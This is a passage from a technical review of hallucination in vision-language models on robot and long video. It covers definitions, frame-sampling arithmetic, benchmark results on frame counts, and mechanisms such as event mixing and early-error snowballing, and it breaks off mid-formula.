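# Hallucination in vision-language models on long video and robot tasks

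## How a vision-language model reads robot video, and what counts as hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video frames and text as input and produces text. Robotics groups use VLMs to describe what a robot's camera shows, score task progress and plan the next step. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM and outputs the robot's movements. Both sometimes hallucinate, meaning they describe or act on something that the camera images do not support. In robot video, the typical hallucination is an event that never happened, such as a successful grasp when the gripper missed.

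Robot video is hard for vision-language models for two reasons. Recordings can be long, so a model may have to process hundreds of frames at once. Robots also fail frequently, so the frames often contradict what the task description suggests will happen. Separating the effects of these two problems requires a clear idea of what the model receives and which mistakes count as hallucination.

### From camera to text

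Software first picks still frames from the video, say one per second. A vision encoder, a network pre-trained to turn pictures into numbers, converts each frame into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent the image's content and layout. The user's prompt becomes text tokens. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it computes weights over its context, which is the whole sequence of tokens from the frames, the prompt and the answer so far. This operation, called attention, combines information from all three.

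Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe this path in *MESH*, a benchmark for video hallucination. They point out that video yields so many visual tokens that designers have to sample aggressively, and a discarded frame may have held an important detail.

A VLM's reading of a frame can also depend on text it wrote earlier. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025), a method for reading robot video one subtask at a time, prompts a VLM to describe each frame and then give a completion percentage. It includes both in the input for the next frame, so if a description is wrong, the model reads the next frame with that error in its context.

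The size of all this is easy to work out for Google's Gemini models. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, gives a default of one frame per second, 258 tokens per frame (66 at low resolution) and 32 tokens per second of audio. For a two-minute recording of a robot clearing a kitchen counter:

- 120 seconds × 1 frame per second = 120 frames
- 120 frames × 258 tokens = 30,960 visual tokens (7,920 at low resolution)
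- 120 seconds × 32 tokens = 3,840 audio tokens

That makes 34,800 tokens, or 290 per second, close to the guide's rounded figure of 300. A developer in *Media Resolution*, a thread on Google's forum, counted about 70 tokens per second at the low setting and about 280 at the high setting, so the documented values are approximate.

Frame count is video length times sampling rate. Ten minutes at one frame per second and two minutes at five frames per second both give 600 frames, or 154,800 visual tokens. A longer video adds new events and objects, which gives the model more chances to mix things up. Denser sampling shows the same events in finer steps, mostly as near-duplicate frames, but may catch something that coarser sampling skipped. For example, a gripper can close and miss in half a second, which can fall entirely between two frames at the default rate. Google warns that fast action may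 lose detail for this reason. If an experiment reports only "more frames", readers can't tell whether it tested longer video or denser sampling.

Many robotics systems fix the frame count instead. *VLAW* (2026), a method that improves a VLA and a learned simulator together, reduces every recorded attempt to 16 frames before a VLM judges it. That gives one frame every half second for an 8-second attempt, but only one every five seconds for an 80-second attempt. Longer attempts therefore lose detail while using the same number of tokens. Schroeder and colleagues allow 30 frames for short tasks and 60 for longer ones. Recent Gemini Flash models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which stretches of video to load and at what rate, so multiplying the video's length by a fixed frame rate no longer predicts what the model has seen.

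### The mug that stays on the table

Suppose a robot has the instruction "pick up the mug". The gripper comes down a few centimetres to one side of the mug, closes on air and rises, leaving the mug where it was. The VLM outputs "the robot is holding the mug".

This is a hallucination on the definition above, since no frame shows the mug in the gripper and several show it on the table. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, set out what such a verdict takes for granted. An evaluator has to choose a reference world $W$ (what is true), a view function $V$ (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when two disagree). The output $y$ breaks down into a set of claims $C(y)$, and a truth function $T$ marks each claim true, false or unknown given the input $x$. The output hallucinates if and only if

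$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

In the mug example, $W$ is the physical scene, $V$ is the set of sampled frames, and the policy is that the scene overrides the instruction. The sentence makes one claim, which is false.

The two definitions can give different results when the camera cannot see the contact point. Suppose the robot's arm hides the mug at the moment of the grasp, and the model outputs the same sentence. If the grasp failed, the claim is false and counts as a hallucination under both definitions. If the grasp succeeded, the claim is true by luck. Liu and colleagues would not call that a hallucination, but it would count as one under a definition based on support from the visual input. The second definition seems better for a robot monitor, because a monitor that guesses right today will guess wrong on some later attempt. Evaluators can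 also treat a statement as inconclusive rather than true or false, as Schroeder and colleagues allow when they compare a model's frame descriptions with the simulator's record of the scene.

Three other mistakes look similar. Here is how each might appear on the same video.

| Output | What is wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot is holding the mug." | No frame shows the mug in the gripper | Hallucination |
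| "The robot is reaching for the bowl." | The mug is in plain view and the model misread it | Perception error |
| "The robot will lift the mug." (before the gripper closes) | The claim is about a moment that no frame shows yet | Wrong forecast |
| "The gripper closed and the mug stayed put, so the mug must be stuck to the table." | The observations are right and the conclusion does not follow | Wrong inference |

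The boundary between hallucination and perception error is the least settled, and usage varies a lot. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes mistakes about colour, shape and number among its ten kinds of hallucination. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) uses the word only for a described object that the model did not recognise and the image does not contain. Hallucination rates under the broad usage are not comparable with rates under the narrow one.

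The output also doesn't reveal what caused an error. If a model wrongly reports that "the robot is holding the mug", the encoder could have failed to resolve a two-centimetre gap, or the instruction to pick up the mug could have supplied the answer. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests these two causes separately on still images. Each of its 124 synthetic scenes contains one object that is out of place and lacks one that belongs there. To test perception, the researchers crop the image around the out-of-place object and ask again whether it is present. To test the influence of expectation, they keep the image unchanged and put a misleading statement before the question, with wording that ranges in steps from "I suspect" to "I am certain". LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, scored 67.9 out of 100 for recognition on the cropped views and 21.8 for resistance to the misleading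 statements. The larger 13B version scored 78.3 and 14.0. It was better at recognition but more easily misled, so better perception alone does not fix errors that come from expectation.

In that test, the user states the expectation bluntly, whereas on a robot the task usually implies it. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) covers a closer case, with questions such as "What is the color of the chair?" about a picture without a chair. The robot equivalent would be asking "When did the robot pick up the mug?" about a video in which it never did, so that the question already contains the false event.

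Forecasts are easier to distinguish from observations, as long as they are worded as forecasts. If a model outputs "The robot is lifting the mug" a moment before the gripper closes, that counts as a hallucination because it states a guess as an observation. Researchers disagree about how to classify faulty inferences. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) treats failures of perception and failures of reasoning as two forms of hallucination. Liu and colleagues exclude planning errors, where the model understands the scene but chooses a bad action, and incentive errors, where training has rewarded confident answers regardless of the model's uncertainty. This separation is useful for robots because clearer frames will not help a model that correctly reports an empty gripper but still sends the arm to the sink.

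### The current classification, and where robots strain it

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey of the field, sorts video hallucinations into two types. In dynamic distortion, the model detects the right things but gets their order, duration, number or identity wrong. One example is semantic aggregation hallucination, where the model reads single frames correctly but assigns their content to the wrong event. In content fabrication, the model makes a claim for which the video offers no clear evidence, relying instead on common associations (such as reporting cooking because the video shows a kitchen) or on the soundtrack.

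Distortion and fabrication differ in whether the video contains visual evidence for the claim. Huang and colleagues give the example output "The person is STANDING UP". This is distortion if the video shows someone sitting down and the model reversed the motion, but fabrication if the video shows no such movement at all. By this test, the sentence about the mug is fabrication. The survey calls this kind object–action, because a gripper and a mug are both in view and the model reports the action that usually follows.

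Retries make it harder to tell distortion from fabrication. Suppose the robot misses the mug, tries again and succeeds, and the model reports a grasp at the first attempt. The full recording contains visual evidence of a grasp, so the model has only misplaced it in time, and the error is distortion. If the model is monitoring the robot live, no grasp has happened yet, so the same claim is fabrication. For streaming video, Huang and colleagues classify each claim within its own time window, which is more useful for a robot that must act on the report at once. A slip may also be in the recording but absent from the 16 frames the model received, so a definition based on "no visual evidence" has to specify whether it means the recording or those frames.

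The survey also defines hallucination as text that contradicts the video, but robot systems produce outputs other than text. A progress score of 100% implies that the mug is where it should be, and an evaluator has to spell out that implication before testing it. A VLA may output only motor commands, and then the error shows in the movement, as when an arm moves as if carrying an object it never grasped (state hallucination). None of the survey's 19 benchmarks uses robot manipulation video. They use mostly short clips of films, cooking, sports, traffic and similar subjects, so their scores are poor evidence about robots, though the survey's categories apply reasonably well.

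### Four jobs, four prices for a false report

A false report does the least harm in description and question answering. If a user asks whether the robot picked up the mug and gets an incorrect yes, the record is wrong, but someone can correct it by watching the video.

Scoring mistakes do more harm, because the score often trains the next version of the robot's control program, its policy. Some systems ask the model for plain success or failure. Others ask for task progress, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the task has advanced, which can fall as well as rise. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, which gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to an attempt that succeeded. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards, the first mistake reinforces the wrong behaviour and the second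 weakens the signal for the right one. *VLAW* reports a similar lean towards optimism in yes/no judgements, and counters it by accepting a "success" only when the model gives the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports that as a policy improves, it can fail less often, but the remaining failures can be harder for an unchanged visual judge to detect.

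When a VLM plans for a robot, its report determines the next step. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that talks with people, tracks progress, plans the steps and hands the movements to a separate VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page lists text as the model's only output, so it is a VLM. If it reports that the gripper is holding the mug when the gripper is empty, the next command is to carry the mug to the sink, and every later step is based on that error.

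Google's *Video understanding* guide for this robotics model shows how developers can ask it for the second at which a task was completed, or for which of five brackets (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) describes progress at the final frame. Google reports that the July 2026 model, which was built for this job, finds key moments with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds, but picks the correct progress bracket only 57.4% of the time. Some of the bracket errors may be small, such as placing 50% progress in the next bracket up, but the announcement does not break them down.

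Errors are hardest to correct in a vision-language-action model (VLA) that acts directly, because it may produce no statement for anyone to check before the arm moves. The result is a wasted motion, a collision or a dropped object.

### Precision, recall and correlation

Most of the evidence on these errors is reported as precision, recall or the share of "yes" answers. Precision is the share of reported events that really happened, and recall is the share of real events that the model reported. If a robot picks up the mug in four of ten videos, a model that answers "yes" when asked about the pickup in all ten has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. High recall with low precision is therefore typical of a model that reports events whether or not they occur. This habit is common enough that Yang and colleagues track the share of "yes" answers separately.

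Correlation measures whether two series of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in step). It suits task progress, and it is most informative when a video contains what Schroeder and colleagues call non-expert states, which are moments that depart from a successful demonstration, such as a missed grasp, a drop, a stall or a recovery. In the mug video, true progress might run 10, 20, 30, 20, 10% as the gripper approaches, misses and withdraws. A model that outputs 20, 40, 60, 80, 100% has a correlation of exactly 0 with those values. If true progress were 10, 20, 30, 40, 50%, the same output would have a correlation of 1, even though every number is double the true value. Correlation doesn't measure whether the values themselves are accurate, so a model can score well and still output 100% when the task is half done.

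## What measurements show as the number of frames grows

More frames usually improve a video model's answers to general questions, up to a point that depends on the model and the question. The effect on hallucinations is less consistent. In some tests hallucinations become rarer with more frames, and in others they stay as common while the model misses fewer real events. The published results conflict less than they appear to, because studies of "more frames" have often changed different things.

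### Duration, sampling rate, frame count and events

The number of events in a video can vary independently of its duration, sampling rate and frame count. A minute of video may show a robot arm waiting or putting away ten objects.

A researcher can double the frame count of a one-minute recording by adding a second minute. If the model then hallucinates more often and the robot is idle throughout the added minute, the increase suggests that the model has trouble with long or repetitive input. The added events could just as well be the cause if the robot keeps working.

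### A curve that rises and then falls

*Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on HAVEN, a set of 6,497 questions about clips of up to 70 seconds, most of which last under 20 seconds. Many questions contrast what the video shows with common knowledge. Others have no valid answer, so the model should say it doesn't know.

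The researchers varied the number of sampled frames for three of the models. Average accuracy rose up to a threshold, then fell. They tentatively attribute the fall to a mismatch between the number of frames in training and at test time. A model trained on 16-frame inputs, for example, has not been trained to attend to ten times as many visual tokens. They ran no training experiments to test this explanation. They also plot an average without naming the three models, so the curve doesn't show the threshold for any particular model.

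Gao and colleagues also plot accuracy against clip length, and it again rises and then falls. They suggest that the sampler may miss the relevant frames in a long video, which would be a problem of too few frames, almost the opposite of the first explanation.

Later results only partly fit the idea of a training mismatch. The model in *Find, Fix, Reason* (2026) was trained on 16 frames per video, then tested at 32 and 64 without further training. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 57.7. Its score rose from 38.1 to 42.0 on the long videos of LVBench, but on the short clips of MVBench it fell from 68.8 to 61.3 at 32 frames and recovered only to 64.6 at 64. If exceeding the training frame count were harmful in itself, the score on long videos should have fallen too. *Find, Fix, Reason* attributes the MVBench result to redundant frames.

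*POINTS-Long* (2026) suggests that the number of tokens may matter more than the number of frames. The base model barely improved between 64 and 128 frames. In a mode that uses far fewer visual tokens, the model kept improving as frames were added, even though it was never trained on more than 128. *VideoKR* (2026) reports that a model trained at 128 frames improved steadily on general video reasoning, from 60.1% accuracy at 16 frames to 65.5% at 128. The mismatch idea predicts this rise, but the sweep stops at the training count, so it can't show whether accuracy falls beyond it.

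Training on more frames may, past some point, make models more likely to hallucinate objects in still images. *Temporal Gains, Spatial Costs* (2026) varied the number of frames during fine-tuning. As the number grew, scores on video benchmarks rose and levelled off, while scores on POPE, a test of whether models report absent objects in still images, rose and then fell.

### Objects need fewer frames than actions

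Yang and colleagues' benchmark MESH, which uses clips from television series, shows how much the effect of adding frames depends on the type of question. For objects, they compared the single frame in which the object appears largest with 32 frames around it. For actions, they compared one frame from the middle of the action with 32 frames. The table gives accuracy on yes/no questions, in percent.

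| Model | Objects, 1 frame | Objects, 32 frames | Actions, 1 frame | Actions, 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 83.7 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 80.9 |
| Aria-23B | 84.2 | 90.0 | 68.5 | 77.5 |
| InternVL-8B | 79.5 | 78.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 88.0 | 85.9 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| LLaVA-NV-32B | 85.7 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 78.4 |

All five models improved on action questions as the number of frames grew. A still picture of a hand on a door handle, for example, doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing. On object questions, two models improved and three got worse. LLaVA-NV-32B had the largest loss, and at 32 frames it answered "yes" to 86.3% of the object questions, although "yes" was correct for only about 51%.

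The single-frame condition is generous because the researchers used their annotations to pick the best frame. A robot monitor has no such annotations, and a single frame chosen at random may not show the object at all. The experiment therefore shows that extra frames can worsen a model's answers when it already has the evidence, but not that one frame is enough in practice.

Another MESH test, on fine details of a person's appearance, kept the frame count at four and changed only where the frames came from. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 78.8% with four adjacent frames around the person's clearest appearance and 70.7% with four frames spread across the whole clip, compared with 77.8% on a single frame. Qwen2VL-7B scored 76.3% on adjacent frames and 67.7% on spread-out ones, compared with 82.3% on a single frame. Spread-out frames can show other people and other moments, so they gave the models more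 irrelevant material at the same frame count.

### Why comparing models shows no trend

A sweep tests one model with different numbers of frames. Many benchmark tables instead compare different models, each with its usual settings, so the effect of frame count can't be separated from other differences. In HAVEN, Video-ChatGPT and Valley-Eagle-7B both received 100 frames but scored 34.7% and 61.3%. LLaVA-v1.5-7B received a single random frame from each video and scored 48.3%, well above Video-ChatGPT.

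Another set of short clips gave the same result. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B answered 26.6% of the yes/no questions about actions correctly from 32 frames, while VILA1.5-13B answered 58.5% correctly from 8. The two models have different vision encoders, language models and training data, any of which could outweigh the effect of 24 extra frames. Since the table has only one frame count per model, the lack of a trend across models doesn't rule out that each would improve with more frames.

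Newer comparisons have the same weakness. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising specialised actions, follows the sampling advice of each model's developers, with some caps to save computing. For a two-minute clip, this means 48 frames for InternVL3.5, 56 for GPT-5, 64 for Molmo2, 120 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 240 for Qwen3-VL. These settings are sensible for comparing complete systems, but the results provide little evidence about the effect of frame count.

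### Sweeps on recent models

The models tested in HAVEN and MESH are now mostly of historical interest. In many tests of general understanding, newer models can take more frames before their performance falls, and sometimes it doesn't fall within the tested range. Newer models still have a threshold, but no single frame count describes it.

*VideoMemBench* (2026), which tests memory in conversations about video, reports higher scores at 64 frames than at 16 for all 13 open models in its frame-count sweep. Qwen3.5-27B scored 25.3% at 16 frames, 29.8% at 64 and 34.3% at 128. In *OmniCompass* (2026), going from 8 to 128 frames improved both Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at answering questions, finding when something happens and finding where it appears. On the benchmark's audio-visual track, however, performance at finding when something happens hardly improved.

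Gains can also stop on one task while continuing on another. *From Cause to Effect* (2026) raised the frame count of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-VL model from 32 to 256. Accuracy on questions about causes rose by 6.1 points on one dataset and 4.6 on the other, but the score for describing the intermediate events levelled off at around 128 frames. *LiteFrame* (2026) describes gains on long-video benchmarks as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the frame count adds about the same amount to the score. Going from 128 to 256 frames would then help about as much as going from 8 to 16, but would require sixteen times as many additional frames.

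Some recent models still get worse past a certain number of frames. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a test of detecting misleading videos, GPT-5.5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus both did better at 64 frames than at 32 or 128. The proposed reason is that extra frames expose small differences that distract the model from the overall story. On *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of videos that present data, doubling the input from 50 to 100 frames lowered InternVL3.5-38B's overall score by 0.6 points. Its score rose 1.4 points on basic reading and fell about 2 on each of the two harder levels. The same change raised Qwen3-VL-32B's overall score by 2.6 points.

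*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) reports several curves that rise and fall between 64 and 256 frames, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so some of the apparent peaks may be noise. On robot video, GPT-5.5's ratings in *RoboJudge* (2026) were about equally accurate at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second.

Model size probably affects whether more frames help, though the evidence is mixed. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on long first-person videos, reports that going from 100 to 400 frames lowered the accuracy of a model with at most 2 billion parameters but raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 11.2 points. The larger model worked inside a multi-step system, so size was not the only difference. *VideoZeroBench* (2026) found no consistent gain from more frames for Qwen3-VL at either 4 or 235 billion parameters.

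Even a large frame count can leave most of a very long video unsampled. Videos in *VideoOdyssey* (2026) average 109 minutes, so sampling 64 frames gives one every 102 seconds, and sampling 256 gives one every 26 seconds. *VideoOdyssey* reports that with more frames, Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose from 38.1% to 40.6%, while Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 45.6% to 44.3%. Such small changes may only mean that the sampled frames missed the relevant seconds at both frame counts.

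Averages also hide differences between questions. *FrameRouter* (2026) compares 48, 64 and 96 frames with the same model, prompt and sampling method. Of the questions the model got wrong at 64 frames, it got 29.8% right at 48 or 96. Some of that is luck, because the model had two more attempts, but the result is a reason to doubt that one frame count suits every question.

### Hallucination needs its own count

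Most of these sweeps measure accuracy, which counts false reports and missed events together. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*. In one part of their benchmark, they insert an advertisement into a longer video and ask yes/no questions. For a science documentary with a hamburger advertisement in the middle, for example, one question is whether the presenter is eating the hamburger, which combines two things the video shows separately. A control question is about a food that never appears, and another is about something the presenter really does.

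Chew and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 9B with 8 to 256 frames. With more frames, the model denied fewer real events but was no less likely to wrongly link the presenter with the hamburger. That error became more common in some other models, which Chew and colleagues attribute to greater exposure to the inserted material. An overall accuracy score could therefore rise without any drop in this kind of hallucination.

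Their comparison across models is weaker evidence about frame count. Evenly spaced frames might have missed the advertisement in models limited to 8, 16 or 32 frames, so the researchers made sure that at least a quarter of the frames came from it. Those models therefore saw a larger share of distracting material than they would in normal use.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging trend in *OmniHalluc-L*, where unmodified models scored higher with more frames. They tested 64, 128 and 256 frames on subsets balanced by question type. Their long videos average 24 minutes. Each pair of questions contains a true claim and a false one that attaches the same evidence to the wrong speaker, scene or moment, and a model scores only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one.

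The two results can both be true. In a 24-minute video, 64 frames are about 23 seconds apart, so extra frames often supply missing evidence. The paired score can also rise because a model recognises more true claims, even if it accepts just as many false ones. To show whether this happened, Dong and colleagues would need to report results for true and false claims separately.

Gong, Sun and Liu (*Beneath the Scores*, 2026) tested older open systems with 16, 32 and 64 frames and found no consistent improvement on hallucination benchmarks. *MoHallBench* (2026), which tests models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for false reports of motion, uses 32 frames on the grounds that performance usually peaks between 16 and 32. This is a reason to choose that setting for small models, but it shouldn't be treated as a limit for large ones.

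Gong and colleagues also tested how accuracy depends on which part of the video a model receives. They used 2,522 questions, 444 of them about hallucination, on videos with a median length of 26 minutes. The evidence for an answer typically lasted 10 seconds. Video-R1, one of the three systems tested, answered 33.3% of questions correctly from the whole video, 47.2% from the stretch with the evidence and 30.6% from a random stretch of the same length. Removing three quarters of the frames from the stretch with the evidence lowered accuracy only a little, but replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the video lowered it more, which fits the MESH result on spread-out frames.

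### What a fair test must hold fixed

Sorting the main comparisons by the four quantities shows how few of them isolate one.

| Comparison | Duration shown | Sampling rate | Frame count | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, more frames per clip | Same | Changed | Changed | Same |
| Gao and colleagues, short and long clips | Changed | Depends on model | Depends on model | Uncontrolled |
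| Yang and colleagues, 1 and 32 frames | Changed | Does not apply to 1 frame | Changed | Uncontrolled |
| Yang and colleagues, adjacent and spread-out frames | Changed | Changed | Same | Uncontrolled |
| Different models on the same clips | Same | Changed | Changed | Same, but the model changed |
| Chew and colleagues, 8 to 256 frames | Same | Changed | Changed | Same |
| *DataVista*, 50 and 100 frames | Same | Changed | Changed | Same |

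A fair sweep over frame counts uses the same model weights, prompt, videos and questions. It also keeps the earlier frames when it adds new ones, as *DataVista* does when it goes from 50 to 100 frames. Evenly spaced sampling doesn't guarantee this. If a sampler starts at the first frame and spaces the rest evenly, its 48-frame and 64-frame selections share only 16 frames. If the one frame that shows a gripper missing a mug is among the 48 but not the 64, using more frames can look harmful only because that frame was dropped.

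The detail in each frame also has to stay the same, but some models use fewer tokens per frame when the input gets longer. For a five-second clip, *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B uses about 4,500 visual tokens at 2 frames per second, 9,000 at 4 and 12,200 at 8. From 4 to 8 frames per second, each frame loses about a third of its tokens, so the lost detail could cancel the benefit of more frames. *VideoHEDGE* (2026) deals with this by varying frame count and resolution separately, from 4 to 30 frames and from 10,000 to 250,000 pixels per frame.

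For a robot, the test could start from a 20-second recording of a failed grasp, sampled at 1, 2 and 4 frames per second so that each set of frames contains the previous one. The frame count then rises from 20 to 80 while the duration and events stay the same. A second experiment could use 80 frames from each of two 80-second versions, one padded with idle time and the other containing further grasp attempts. The results of each run should separate grasps the model reported that did not happen from grasps it missed, and at least one run should use more frames than the model was trained on.

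## How errors arise when a model combines many frames

Researchers have four main explanations for why a model that reads single frames well still makes false reports about a whole video. The model may assign a detail to the wrong event, carry an early mistake forward, spread its attention over too many near-identical frames, or rely on its own earlier text instead of the newest frame. The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. Some experiments change the model's input or training and measure the effect. Others only record where attention goes when the model makes a mistake, so they can't show whether the attention caused it.

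### Details assigned to the wrong event

Suppose a robot misses a mug and then picks up a spoon. If the model reports that the robot picked up the mug, that is a semantic aggregation hallucination (SAH), an error that mixes details from separate events. SAH therefore can't explain a false report about a video that contains only one missed grasp.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ELV-Halluc*, built a benchmark that separates SAH from other errors. Their 200 YouTube videos last 11 minutes on average, and each contains two to ten distinct events, such as the items in a news broadcast. For selected events, the benchmark has three captions. In one example, they read roughly as follows:

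- True: a presenter reports on measles in front of a picture of a vaccine box.
- False, in-video: the picture shows the American and Ukrainian flags, a detail from another news item.
- False, out-of-video: the picture shows a COVID-19 test, which never appears in the broadcast.

The model answers yes or no to whether each caption is totally correct. It gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one. Many kinds of error can make a model accept a false caption, but only the in-video caption contains something the model could have picked up from another event. Lu and colleagues therefore estimate SAH from the difference between the two accuracies:

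$$\text{SAH ratio}=\frac{\text{OutAcc}-\text{InAcc}}{1-\text{InAcc}}$$

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, got 14.4% of in-video pairs and 22.0% of out-of-video pairs right. Dividing the 7.6-point difference by the 85.6% of in-video pairs it got wrong gives a ratio of about 9%. The other 91% of those failures would probably have occurred with an invented detail too. None of the 16 models had a ratio above 10%, so SAH does occur on this test but accounts for a small share of the errors.

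Low ratios are hard to interpret because most of the models did very badly. Guessing at random would get 25% of pairs right, and only four models beat that. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had drafted the captions, so its score isn't comparable with the others. A model that answers "yes" to everything fails every pair but gets a ratio of 0, the same as a model that never confuses events. *EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5% for a system that chooses which parts of a video to watch, down from 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Gong and colleagues ran the same system, they measured a ratio of −0.5% and an accuracy of only 0.6%, so we can't tell from that ratio whether the system confuses events.

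The number of events in a video seems to matter more than its length. Lu and colleagues tested four models of different sizes and families and found that the SAH ratio rose with the number of events but had no consistent relationship with duration. They compared different videos, so something else about the ones with more events could explain the rise.

Lu and colleagues also argue that models are most prone to SAH on details that change quickly. Across the 14 open models, the average gap between out-of-video and in-video accuracy was 6.1 points for visual details such as colour and on-screen text, 4.1 for objects, 2.8 for actions and −0.8 for general statements such as "Team A is leading". The largest and smallest gaps fit the argument, but the gap was larger for objects than for actions, which they class as changing faster. If they are right about speed, the state of a gripper would be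 a risky detail, because a gripper can open and close within a second.

More frames raised both accuracy and the SAH ratio in most of the models the researchers tested. They suggest that extra frames reduce a model's general uncertainty about the video but also give it more material to mix up. However, the ratio can rise without any increase in SAH. If in-video accuracy goes from 10% to 30% and out-of-video accuracy from 16% to 36%, the gap stays at 6 points, but the ratio rises from 6.7% to 8.6% because the gap is divided by the in-video failure rate, which falls from 90% to 70%.

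Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a better position encoding, the part of the input that gives each token's place in the sequence. The usual method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the numbers in each token by an angle that depends on its position. Video versions treat time separately from position within a frame, which should help a model track what happened when. In versions of the older Qwen2-VL model, the SAH ratio was 1.82% with ordinary RoPE and 0.88% with the VideoRoPE variant.

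This apparent improvement rests on small counts. Out of 1,600 pairs of each kind, the model got 15 in-video and 44 out-of-video pairs right with ordinary RoPE, and 19 and 33 with VideoRoPE. The ratio fell mostly because the model became worse at rejecting invented details. VideoRoPE also beat the next-best variant by only one pair, so this experiment provides almost no evidence that position encoding reduces SAH.

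The other remedy, direct preference optimisation (DPO), worked better. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Here, each prompt asked for a caption of a particular stretch of video. The preferred answer was the true caption, and the rejected answer contained a false detail. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 64 frames.

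| Training | Pairs | Accuracy | SAH ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.9% | 8.3% |
| False details from the same video | 4,000 | 16.2% | 6.0% |
| False details from outside the video | 4,000 | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Both | 8,000 | 16.4% | 8.4% |

Training against details from the same video cut the SAH ratio by 2.3 points, or 27.7%. Adding the out-of-video pairs cancelled the benefit, so the training has to target this particular confusion. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the runs, which is expected if SAH is a small share of the errors.

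### Early mistakes that spread

An early mistake may also affect how a model interprets later frames, which researchers call snowballing. If the model misreads the first frames of the mug video as showing the gripper around the mug, it may interpret the later frames as showing the robot lifting and carrying it.

*Mementos* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of snowballing. When GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, both now old, described sequences of images from daily life, their recall of objects and actions fell as the number of events grew. This is weak evidence, because recall measures what a model leaves out, and a sequence with more events gives it more to leave out.

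The robot sequences are more relevant to false reports. GPT-4V's recall for robot actions was 60.7% but its precision was 24.4%, so about three quarters of the actions it described matched nothing in the human description. The scoring relied on keywords, so some of these may have been real actions described in unusual words. In one sequence, a robot arm opened a drawer by gripping its side. The model correctly reported that the arm opened the drawer, but wrongly reported that it grabbed the handle.

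*Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (You, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests snowballing more directly. It studies behavioural hallucinations, which are invented actions, such as a model saying that a child is washing a bowl when the bowl is only sitting on the table. The researchers grouped videos by length (under 2 minutes, 2 to 10 minutes, and over 10 minutes). The share of responses with a hallucination rose with length, especially for invented actions. It also rose when they sampled 2 or 3 frames per second instead of 1.

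The comparison by length has the problem described in the previous section, since longer videos also contain more events. The comparison by sampling rate avoids this problem. However, a 10-minute video at 3 frames per second produces 1,800 frames, and a mismatch between that number and the number of frames used in training could explain the increase just as well as snowballing.

You et al. then divided each sequence into ten equal parts and blurred the frames in one part or covered 20% of the image. Disturbing the first tenth increased invented actions the most, and disturbing the final frames made almost no difference. Because the researchers changed the input themselves, this is causal evidence that early frames have more influence.

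The study's text states that noise in the first 10% of frames "accounts for 76.7% of all behavioral hallucination", while noise in the middle frames contributes 42%. These figures add up to 118.7%, so they can't both be shares of one total. The graph's caption describes them as hallucination rates after disturbing each stage. Most likely, then, 76.7% of responses contained an invented action after noise in the first tenth of frames, and 42% did after noise in the middle. The study never states the denominator, so neither figure should be quoted as a share of all hallucinations.

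Early frames may matter more because each token in a typical language model draws information only from the tokens before it. The first frame can therefore influence the model's internal representation of every later frame, but a later frame can't correct the representation of the first. Early frames may also matter because they introduce the people and objects. To show that errors spread, an experiment would have to compare the model's descriptions of later events after a correct and an incorrect reading of the first frame.

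The proposed remedy, SHE (Sequence Hallucination Eradication), works on the model's internal representations without retraining it. It first averages the vectors for the words that describe an action and compares the result with the vectors for patches of the image. If no patch is similar, SHE treats the action as hallucinated. It then gathers the patch's features from neighbouring frames, using a wider window of frames for actions with more uncertain representations. Finally, it changes each visual feature $E$ along the direction of the action's vector $e$:

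$$E' = E-\alpha\,\frac{E\cdot e}{\lVert e\rVert^2}\,e$$

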